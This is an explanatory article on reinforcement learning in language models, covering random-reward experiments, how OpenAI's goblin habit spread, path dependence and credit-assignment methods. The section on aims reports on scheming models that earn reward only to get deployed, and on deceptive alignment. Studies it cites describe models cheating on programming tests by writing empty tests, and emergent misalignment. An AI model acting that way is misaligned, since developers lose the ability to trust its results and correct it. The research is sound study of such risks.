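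The pattern was similar in eight random-reward runs from each of 12 checkpoints across the selective stage. Of these 96 runs, 55 ended below their starting score and 40 above it. The average score still rose from 18.5% to about 22%, because a model that starts near 20% has much more room to rise than to fall. With correct rewards, 44 of 48 runs from these checkpoints ended above 95%.

Of the 96 runs, 35 scored at least 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 finished at or above that level. Later coin tosses could undo the lucky gains from earlier ones.

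Reporting only the best run also reintroduces information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs can add at most three bits of information, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Even so, the choice can greatly change the reported result. For the first of the 12 checkpoints, final scores ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

The training settings gave chance an unusually large effect. Mao and colleagues used only four responses to a single problem for each update, whereas Shao and colleagues averaged over 128 responses. Mao and colleagues also chose their step size after more than 1,200 exploratory runs.

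### What the lucky runs changed

The lucky runs probably did not learn arithmetic from scratch. Their models gave correct numbers more often, but not in the way the prompt asked. The prompt asked for the answer on a separate line in a particular format, but the main scoring method also accepted a number found elsewhere in the response. When Mao and colleagues required the correct format, all 15 runs that had ended at 50% or more fell below that level, and 11 scored zero.

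A model can score far below its ability because it keeps writing after it has answered. One untrained OLMo 3 checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, so the scoring program sometimes picked up a number from the wrong place. Its score rose from 15.5% to 53% when the program read only the first part of each response. A few updates that happened to teach a model when to stop could produce a similar jump. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may have a superficial cause of this kind.

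Random rewards could change a model's scores even when the training problems were meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Of 32 runs, four gained more than ten points, with a best score of 68.5%, and eight fell to 5% or below. When they removed the instruction too, the scores in all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training changed the weights by a similar amount in both cases. Random rewards seem to affect mathematical performance mainly when the prompt leads the model to produce mathematical text, because only then do the rewards act on its mathematical habits.

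### Separating tendencies, bias and chance

Repeating a run helps separate the algorithm's bias from chance, because a bias moves most runs in the same direction while chance scatters them. When Shao and colleagues repeated random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the runs with clipping consistently improved, but those without it showed no meaningful improvement on average. Clipping was probably much of the reason this model's runs moved in the same direction, although the comparison is weaker because some of the runs without clipping made fewer updates. Whether making likely behaviour more likely raised the score depended on what the model already tended to do and on how poorly the default prompt had elicited it.

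Chance played a larger part in the OLMo 2 runs, which often moved in opposite directions from the same starting point. Clipping could have affected fewer than 0.2% of the updates in the main experiments. However, chance may not explain all of the average change, because the random-reward runs included a small extra training term that did not depend on the reward and did not necessarily average to zero.

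Even without that term, updates that average zero can change a behaviour on average. Mao and colleagues give an approximation for a smoothly varying behaviour, such as the probability of using a phrase:

average change ≈ ½ × α² × tr(H × C)

Here α is the step size, H describes how the behaviour curves as the weights change, and C describes how much the updates vary in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up their combined effects. As with the logistic curve earlier, the average rises where the curve bends upwards and falls where it bends downwards. The updates can therefore bias the behaviour, but the bias won't necessarily improve the model.

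The model's existing tendencies limit the effects of both bias and luck. In the shared-response experiment, the earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint never scored above 14%, even with the same coin tosses that took the later one to 80%. The earlier checkpoint could learn from correct rewards, which raised its score to between 61.5% and 90.5% in four other runs. Random rewards could make use of abilities that were already easy to elicit, but they could not guide the model towards those that needed more development.

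Random rewards also don't train a model out of a habit when a better method becomes available. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, its use of code rose sharply, then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. When coin tosses decided the rewards, its use of code rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

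## How a learned habit spreads, and whether aims could form the same way

Training a language model on one kind of prompt can change its responses to others. For example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward and follows it through several models. The cause was a consistent bias in that reward, not noise, so the case shows how a habit spreads and persists once training has strengthened it, but it is not evidence that luck can start one.

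### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the text needs to communicate. A rise in frequency is therefore not enough to identify one, and the paper recommends comparing a model's prose with other writing for similar purposes and readers. A fantasy story, for example, may well need to mention goblins. OpenAI later made a similar distinction when it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that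 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to make it mention goblins, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

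### Telling a biased reward from luck

A reward unrelated to creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with creatures ahead in 16 of them. If the datasets are independent, an unrelated reward would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It would be even less likely if there were more datasets.

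OpenAI compared responses to the same task, which controlled for task difficulty. If the model had used creature metaphors mostly in easy tasks, responses with goblins would have scored higher overall even if mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward.

The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because two responses to the same task can differ in more than one word. A playful response may be more likely both to mention a goblin and to score well for its playfulness. Goblins would then become more common because they accompany a rewarded style, like the useless phrase that accompanied a better method in an earlier example. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again. If the score fell, the reward favoured the word itself. In either case, the reward consistently made goblins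 more common, so training again with the same reward would probably bring them back.

Another test is to repeat the training with different random seeds. In the random-reward runs with OLMo 2, the results varied widely between seeds. Using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

| Scores on the same task | Runs with different seeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher with the habit | Habit grows in most runs | The reward favours the habit or something that accompanies it |
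| About equal | Habit grows in some runs and shrinks in others | Luck |
| About equal | Habit grows in most runs | The algorithm pushes one way, perhaps by amplifying a tendency of the starting model |

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all mentioned goblins. Developers often train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote, so a habit that began by luck could also recur from one model to the next. The three models therefore do not count as repeated runs.

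Luck can also affect runs whose reward is biased. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that pushed models towards harmful behaviour such as giving risky advice. Without countermeasures, the behaviour rose close to its maximum, but the time at which it appeared varied widely between seeds. The researchers also tried several ways of tying the behaviour to one prompt so that it would not spread, and all but one failed in at least one run. In these experiments, the reward determined the direction of training, while luck affected the timing. Luck could also determine whether the behaviour spread when a countermeasure was only partly effective.

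### Spread through shared weights

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that the mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. If the updates raised the word's logit by a similar amount everywhere, we would expect its frequency to rise by a similar proportion everywhere. Raising the logit by 1.1 roughly triples any small probability, so a word that goes from 1% to 3% of responses under the Nerdy prompt would go from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere. The habit would have spread fully in relative terms, but most uses of "goblin" would still appear under the Nerdy prompt.

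Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some habits spread further than others. They trained copies of two small models to mention goblins, using imitation of examples and no reward. During training, each copy saw only one system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. They did the same with three other behaviours, using 15 prompts for each of the four, which gave 120 trained models. They then measured the gap between a behaviour's frequency under the training prompt and its frequency under the others.

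Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant it resembles without special instructions, and that this persona influences its responses under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads. Training under a prompt that calls up a very different character mostly changes something specific to that character. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from the default before training. Prompts that moved it further tended to have a wider gap, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

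Earlier training can also make a later habit spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, then taught it, under other prompts, to praise the user before solving a problem. Although the first stage did not involve praise, it cut the gap for sycophancy from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4. In another test, they trained a model with a "Playful Mentor" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it did by default. The gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3, while the gap for cheating on programming tests disappeared.

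The gap of 61.9 points seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, since a goblin habit learned under a playful prompt stayed mostly confined to that prompt. But Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, whereas OpenAI compared relative increases. In the example above, both frequencies triple, yet the gap between them grows from about 1 point to about 3. ChatGPT had also gone through many more stages of training than these small models, which may have helped the habit spread.

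Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by applying a KL penalty only to the model's responses under the default prompt. When they trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without reducing them under the training prompt.

They then tried the penalty in reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a programming task that the model could pass by writing its own empty test. Without the penalty, the model cheated in about half its responses under the training prompt and slightly more often under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it kept most of its gains in accuracy and cheated in at most 0.2% of responses under any prompt, including the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model seldom sample cheating responses,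 so reinforcement learning had few of them to strengthen.

### Spread through reused outputs

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

It describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain a goblin, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then save some of its responses as examples for further training, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, companies often save a model's successful answers and reasoning and use them to train its successors.

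Copying alone does not make a habit more common on average. If 1% of the saved responses mention goblins, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention goblins in about 1% of its own. The frequency can drift by chance, depending on which examples are chosen, as flower colours do in the Wright–Fisher model, but a steady rise requires something that favours the habit. If the selection process were 20% more likely to keep a response with a goblin than one without, mentions would rise from 1% to about 6% of responses after ten rounds of selection and copying.

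Training new models on saved responses could therefore preserve a habit that began by accident. A chance reward might make a useless phrase common in one model, and later models trained on its responses could pick up the phrase, even if it neither helps with the task nor earns more reward on average.

Removing examples of a habit from the training data may not always stop it from spreading. Forethought cites experiments in which one model picked up another's intentions by learning from its text, although the researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student model came to view a particular subject positively even though the text had been screened by a filter that had been given the subject. Forethought still expects narrow, obvious habits to be fairly easy to train away, and is more concerned about abstract goals.

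OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit.

### From habits to aims

An aim or motive is harder to define than a verbal tic. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. An aim could therefore affect a model's choices in situations that never came up in training, whereas a habit of writing "goblin" affects one choice of word.

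Reinforcement learning on narrow tasks can change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), rewarding wrong answers in a few narrow subjects made reasoning models behave badly in unrelated subjects too. The reward was a single number for each response, which carries much less information than a set of examples. The paper suggests that this was enough because the model already contained a representation of misaligned behaviour that training could draw on. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training.

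The reward in that experiment consistently favoured wrong answers, so we can't tell from the result whether luck could have a similar effect. It might if a model's final motives depend heavily on what it happened to learn first, which researchers call path dependence. This is less likely if later rewards gradually remove whatever doesn't help the model earn them.

### Do early accidents last?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) contrasts training with high and low path dependence. When path dependence is high, runs with the same setup can produce very different models, depending on what happens along the way. When it is low, similar runs end with essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on.

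Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT trained on the same data sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of data, and reinforcement learning can succeed in one run and fail in another with exactly the same settings. As evidence for low path dependence, small networks that learn arithmetic can perform erratically for a long time and then settle on an exact method, a phenomenon called grokking. Another study estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give a particular solution, and found that ordinary training reached it about as often. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

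The BERT experiments bear on how much runs with different seeds vary, and grokking bears on whether circuits learned early survive to the end of training. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) separate these questions, among others, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They suspect that the answers are correlated but take no position on what they are. An accidental aim needs both kinds of path dependence, because chance must give one run an aim that another lacks, and the aim must then survive the rest of training.

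Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested whether a learned aim survives later training. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Another 96 then learned to reach a second kind, such as a red ring. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

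The agents kept a preference for features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An agent gives each feature a value and scores an object by adding up the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a target, and doesn't change the values of other features. Suppose the target is 2, every value starts at zero, and the agent learns about all features equally fast.

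| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

After learning about red crosses, the agent already scores a red ring at 1 because it is red. Training therefore adds only 1 more, split between "red" and "ring". The value of "cross" doesn't change, so in this simplified version the agent ends up preferring the first goal to the one it trained on last.

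The full model, which lets the agent learn about some features faster than others, predicted the agents' choices well. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

The experiment shows that an early goal can outlast the reward that produced it, but it doesn't test whether a goal can form by luck. The researchers chose the first goal and rewarded it consistently for millions of steps, and they trained each agent with only one seed. The second stage also did nothing to discourage the old goal, because its mazes contained only the new object. If some of those mazes had also contained a red cross, going to it first would have wasted time and lowered the return.

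### Selection by reward

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect later rewards to matter more. In their behavioral selection model, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. Suppose early luck gives a coding agent a preference for very short programs. Whenever this preference makes a program fail a test, the agent gets less reward and the updates tend to weaken the preference. Over many tasks, a motive that reduces reward should lose influence to one that increases it.

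The argument requires training to select the motives that help. Mallen and Shlegeris say in a footnote that reinforcement learning can do this, because it strengthens actions in proportion to reward, along with the patterns of computation that favoured those actions. But as the toy network showed, a single update strengthens a rewarded action whether or not it caused the reward, and a small loss of reward takes many attempts to detect. Selection should therefore work well against an accidental motive that often reduces reward by a lot, and poorly against one that seldom does.

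The model must also sample higher-reward behaviour for reward to select it. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that tries a way of cheating early in training, gets caught a few times and stops trying. A subtler version of the cheat would have earned more, but the AI never discovers it. This is a form of lock-in, and training may end before the model recovers. The accident of getting caught early would have kept this model from cheating.

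Mallen and Shlegeris consider this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and concede that, if it is strong, their model won't do much to predict motives. They also do not expect training to produce the best possible behaviour. Current models probably miss many rewarding ways to cheat because they never try them, so they stay closer to what they learned from text.

High path dependence would not necessarily preserve early accidents, either. In Hubinger's example, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a game level because the coin was always there. If the coin is moved, that habit earns less reward. In his high-path-dependence scenario, Hubinger assumes that training eventually includes enough variety to expose such mistakes, and he expects rough early aims to then improve or give way to a better understanding of what the training rewards. What the model learns first may still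 affect how it develops later, even if its first aims do not survive.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Selection cannot favour one motive over another if both lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could, in principle, all earn the most reward. An AI might pursue reward for its own sake. It might be what they call a schemer, which earns reward only so that developers will deploy it and it can pursue some other long-term goal. Or it might have a collection of narrower motives that together suit its training tasks. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that AIs with these different motives could behave very differently after deployment, even if they behaved alike in training.

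The schemer is the clearest case in which an accident could determine a model's aim. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to earn reward during training. If two such goals produce exactly the same responses, the difference between them doesn't affect reward, much like a neutral habit. The model's goal could then depend on chance or on what it learned earlier.

Chance need not decide which motives an AI learns. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training may favour motives that are simpler to represent, quicker to act on or more familiar from human text. These influences would push every training run towards the same motives, so luck would matter only where they did not settle the outcome. They also mention that a schemer's original goal might fade. If the AI does nothing in training except earn reward, it may gradually lose the mechanisms for pursuing anything else and come to seek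 reward for its own sake.

For other kinds of AI, an aim is less likely than a phrase to have no effect on reward. A model can write "Note that" in every kind of task without losing reward, but an aim that influences its actions will sometimes conflict with what a task rewards, and more often as the tasks become more varied. An accidental aim has the best chance of lasting if it seldom affects behaviour in training, or if the model pursues it by doing whatever earns reward.

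None of these studies tested whether chance rewards have ever given a language model a lasting aim. To test this, researchers could train many copies of a model with different random seeds, then put them in situations where motives that earned equal reward in training would lead to different actions. If the copies consistently disagreed, that would be evidence of accidental aims. The runs with risky advice come closest to this test because only their seeds differed, but their training consistently pushed the models towards the harmful behaviour.

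Developers also select among models, which Mallen and Shlegeris count as another influence on the motives a model ends up with. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins, traced them to a reward and changed the training. They could have done the same with an accidental aim that affected the model's behavior noticeably in ordinary use or in tests. But if a model with such an aim behaved exactly as its developers intended in those situations, they would have no reason to reject it.

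## What removes accidental habits and what lets them last

A habit that lowers reward should become less common on average, though chance can make it more common for a while. A habit that doesn't affect reward has no such tendency to fade, so only something other than the reward can remove it.

### The race between cost and chance

Suppose a model opens a share p of its responses with a useless phrase that lowers expected reward by d. One logit controls p, the baseline is the model's average reward, and individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of s. The average advantage is then −d(1 − p) for responses with the phrase and +dp for the rest. Weighting each kind of update by how often it happens gives the average change in the logit per response:

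α × [p(1 − p) × (−d(1 − p)) − (1 − p)p × dp] = −α × d × p(1 − p)

The random part of each update has a variance of about α²s²p(1 − p), as in neutral drift. After n responses, the steady push adds up to αdp(1 − p)n. The random changes partly cancel, so they typically add up to only αs√(p(1 − p)n). The two are equal when

n = s² / (d² × p(1 − p))

The table uses s = 0.5, the value for a model that is right half the time.

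| Cost of the habit, d | How often the model uses it, p | Responses until the steady push catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% or 99% | about 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | any | never |

Even at that point, the phrase has become more common in about 16% of runs. After four times as many responses, that share falls to about 2%.

The step size cancels out of the formula, but it affects how far the logit moves at random before the steady push matches this random movement. That distance is typically αs²/d. With d = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it is 2.5, enough to take a habit from 50% to 92% or 8%. The formula assumes that p hardly changes, so it is only a rough guide in this case. With α = 0.01, the distance is 0.25 and the formula works well.

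The calculation also assumes that responses are independent, that the phrase always lowers the reward by the same amount, and that Adam, clipping and truncated sampling do not distort the updates. Under whole-response credit, s includes the chance variation in reward from everything else the model wrote.

Removing a habit takes longer than showing that it is harmful. Without noise, plain policy gradient needs about 108/(αd) single-response updates to reduce a habit from 50% to 1%. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.01, that is 108,000 updates. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly another 900,000 updates, because the model seldom uses the phrase and so is seldom penalized for it.

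### When the grader makes mistakes

When a grader makes random errors, the reward reflects only part of the harm a habit does. Rad and colleagues describe such a grader by Youden's index, J, the probability that it passes a right answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. A perfect grader has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a grader that is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one has a negative J.

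On average, a right answer therefore earns J more than a wrong one, and a habit that lowers accuracy by d lowers average reward by J × d. If the grader gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong, J is 0.5 and the steady push against the habit halves. For a model that is right half the time, the noise stays the same, so the number of responses in the table's second row rises from 10,000 to 40,000.

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for w, the probability of a wrong answer. In its simplest form, w changes at a rate proportional to

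−(J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. If it is positive, wrong answers die out, however slowly. If it is zero, they drift, and if it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues summarize this as noise changing the "rate, not fate" of training, provided J stays above zero. By their estimate, J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

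In one test, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming and deliberately corrupted the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Accuracy after 1,410 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
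| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory, but the runs were too short to show that the noisy graders would eventually produce the same accuracy as the perfect one. The collapse in the last row is much larger than its slightly negative J would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a failing model writes longer responses and the software gives zero to any response over the length limit, which lowers the effective J further.

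The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When the model is wrong 87% of the time, a grader that fails most right answers gives almost every answer a zero, so σ is small and the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast as with the grader that passes most wrong answers. The prediction reverses late in training, when w shrinks like 1/t² if the grader never fails a right answer and only like 1/t otherwise. Rad and colleagues cite the difference between the two rows as support for these late rates, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what those rates predict and fits the early prediction better.

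This assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the habit. With J = 0.5, a phrase that lowers accuracy by one percentage point lowers the pass rate by half a point. A grader that is half a point more lenient towards responses containing the phrase would cancel that drop, and any more leniency would make training favour the phrase, as OpenAI's reward favoured mentions of goblins.

### Larger batches

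Averaging B responses in each update divides the variance of the update by B and leaves the steady push unchanged. The model still needs 10,000 responses before the steady push matches the random drift, but at 1,000 responses per update, that takes only ten updates. When α is 0.1, the habit's logit typically drifts by 0.0025 over those responses, instead of 2.5 with one response per update. A smaller step size has a similar effect, so a trainer who raises the step size in proportion to the batch loses this benefit.

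Larger batches slow the drift of a neutral habit but don't push it in any direction. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the noise that causes this drift is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size.

### Baselines that account for luck

The average-reward baseline can prevent lock-in, but it does not identify which rewards were lucky. A baseline can identify them if it uses information available only afterwards.

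*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays a poor game of soccer with children she has just met. Her team wins because her partner, Megan, is very good. Before the game, Alice had no reason to expect more than a 50% chance of winning, so the win exceeds an ordinary baseline and reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account after the game would predict the win and give Alice almost no credit.

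Suppose half of all partners are strong, and a team wins 90% of its games with a strong partner and 10% with a weak one. The noise s is then 0.5 with the ordinary baseline and 0.3 with the hindsight baseline. With the hindsight baseline, Alice would need 3,600 games instead of 10,000 for the harm from a habit with d = 0.01 and p = 50% to equal the noise.

The hindsight information must not depend on the action being evaluated. If it does, subtracting the baseline also removes the effect of the action, and useful actions get no credit either. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to summarize the whole attempt in a way that predicts the return, and a second to predict the action from that summary. Training penalizes the first network for including information that helps the second predict the action. They prove that if the summary is independent of the action, the average update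 stays the same and the variance of the advantage is no higher than with an ordinary baseline.

In one test, an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples in a second room and then open a door for a small reward. The value of the apples varied randomly between episodes, which hid the benefit of taking the key. An ordinary actor-critic agent, which uses a learned value as its baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method solved the task quickly and consistently. In another test, each episode mixed several tasks. The new method solved all of them within 500 million steps, while the ordinary agent still failed the ones with small rewards after 2 billion.

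The method did worse in a simple bandit with very little noise, because the summary still contained some information about the action. The learner therefore counted part of the reward caused by its actions as luck.

When a language model writes an opening phrase, much of the luck in the reward that follows comes from the model's own later tokens. Mesnard and colleagues count later actions as chance when they evaluate an earlier one, so a hindsight baseline could in principle include those tokens. But the later text can also depend on the opening phrase, and the baseline's summary of that text would have to leave out whatever does.

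### Credit for making a difference

Another approach keeps the reward as it is and changes how much of it each action receives. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, credit an action according to whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), can calculate this by comparing two probabilities:

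contribution = P(action | situation, reward) / P(action | situation) − 1

If a phrase appears in half of all responses and in half of the rewarded ones, its contribution is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. If it instead appears in 62% of the rewarded ones, its contribution is 0.62/0.5 − 1 = 0.24. A single group of responses is too small to measure this reliably. In the earlier example, the useless phrase appeared in three of the four right responses, which would give it a contribution of 0.5. The learner therefore has to use many attempts to estimate how often the phrase appears in rewarded responses, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the credit.

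An older method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, can base the comparison on the state in which the reward arrived, which for a language model is the complete text. If the text contains the phrase, the probability that the model wrote it is 1, so the phrase would get credit for every reward that followed it. COCOA uses a representation of the rewarding event instead. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) reports that this reduces the spurious credit, but that COCOA still needs a learned model to estimate the counterfactual.

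Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the return itself. They treat chance events as the moves of an imaginary second player, called nature. The return is then the expected return at the start, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus the advantages of nature's moves (luck). *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the luck in one step as

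γ × (value of the next state − average value of the states that could have come next)

When a language model picks a token, only one next state is possible, so the environment adds no luck until an unreliable grader scores the output. A lucky guess by the model therefore counts as skill, but the credit goes to the tokens that made the guess, not to the opening phrase. Pan and Schölkopf use this division between skill and luck to learn from attempts made by other or older policies. In tests on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, ignoring the corrections that such data requires could lead to worse policies.

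### A test with known skill and luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compared several of these methods on a task where they knew the correct credit. The agent makes about 100 choices, of which at most two matter. The first choice leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last choice determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward and no later choice affects it.

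In a small version of the task, the last choice on the luck branch had no effect, but most of the methods gave it some credit. Only the exact advantage and Li and colleagues' method gave it zero.

One method replays an attempt with some actions drawn again from the policy. Wherever the replay matches the original, the method keeps the same random events, so their effects cancel when the learner compares the two returns. It then divides the difference among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

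With no added noise, several existing methods learned the full task at least as well as the new method. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method did best. All the others got worse, including COCOA and the method of Mesnard and colleagues, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. The new method's replays doubled the steps per episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

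Li and colleagues prove that their credit-assignment method leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. The method therefore shows sooner that a harmful habit lowers reward, but it does not push training to remove a neutral one. If credit were exact, a neutral habit would have an advantage of zero every time the model used it, so its probability would stop drifting and remain at whatever level it had reached.

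### Credit for single steps in language models

A language model can easily restart from the middle of a response. VinePPO, a 2024 method, uses this to estimate the value of a partial response by having the model finish it several times and measuring the success rate. A step's credit is the change in that rate from before the step to after it.

For example, a model may have almost finished a correct solution, with a 99% chance of success, when it adds a useless remark. If it finishes the response nine times from before the remark and nine times from after it, there is about an 83% chance that all 18 attempts succeed, in which case the remark gets zero credit. If only half the responses to that problem were right, GRPO would give the remark in this correct response an advantage of +1.

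The extra attempts use computing time that could have gone into a larger batch. They help most when the earlier text has already largely decided the outcome, because they keep luck from before the step out of the step's credit. An opening phrase has no earlier text, so finishing the response many times after it works much like collecting a larger batch.

Several methods from 2026 avoid most of this computation by estimating what would have happened. Zhang describes one called C3, for agents that work over many turns. It replaces one turn with a default, estimates the return that would have followed and subtracts this from the actual return. It usually does not run the environment again, so a language model has to predict the rest of the attempt. Zhang warns that the credit depends on the choice of default and model, and that access to the outcome is not enough to separate luck from contribution.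 A model given a successful outcome could credit a useless step because the attempt succeeded, as whole-response credit does.

Lou and colleagues use a signal that takes less computation, reducing the credit for tokens that the model considered very unlikely. When they doubled the length of training, ordinary GRPO's score on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then fell, while the score with reduced credit kept rising, so longer training alone did not solve the problem. Reducing the credit gave an average score of 31.7, compared with 29.1 for removing it, which suggests that some of the unlikely tokens were worth learning.

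This method can catch a stray phrase the first few times it appears, but not once it is an established habit, because a phrase the model writes in half its responses is no longer unlikely.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly. Because training can calculate it directly from the model's probabilities, it can change a habit that has no effect on the task reward. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, if z is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, it changes at the rate

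(difference in their scores) − εz

where ε is the weight of the entropy bonus. If the scores are equal, z shrinks steadily towards zero and the two responses become equally likely.

The bonus also makes wrong responses more likely. If right responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, each wrong response ends up about exp(−1/ε) times as likely as each right one. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.0045%. But if there are 100,000 times as many wrong responses as right ones, the model would still answer wrongly more than four times as often as rightly. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore suggest a second term that penalizes similarity among correct solutions only. This would help preserve different methods of solving a problem, but it would not affect the "Note that" habit if the measure of similarity ignores wording.

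A KL penalty pulls a habit back towards its frequency in the reference model. For a single choice that costs d in expected reward, the best trade-off between the reward and a penalty of weight β is

logit = reference logit − d/β

The table uses β = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*.

| Habit in the reference model | After training, if it costs 0.01 | After training, if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
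| 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 88% | 42% |

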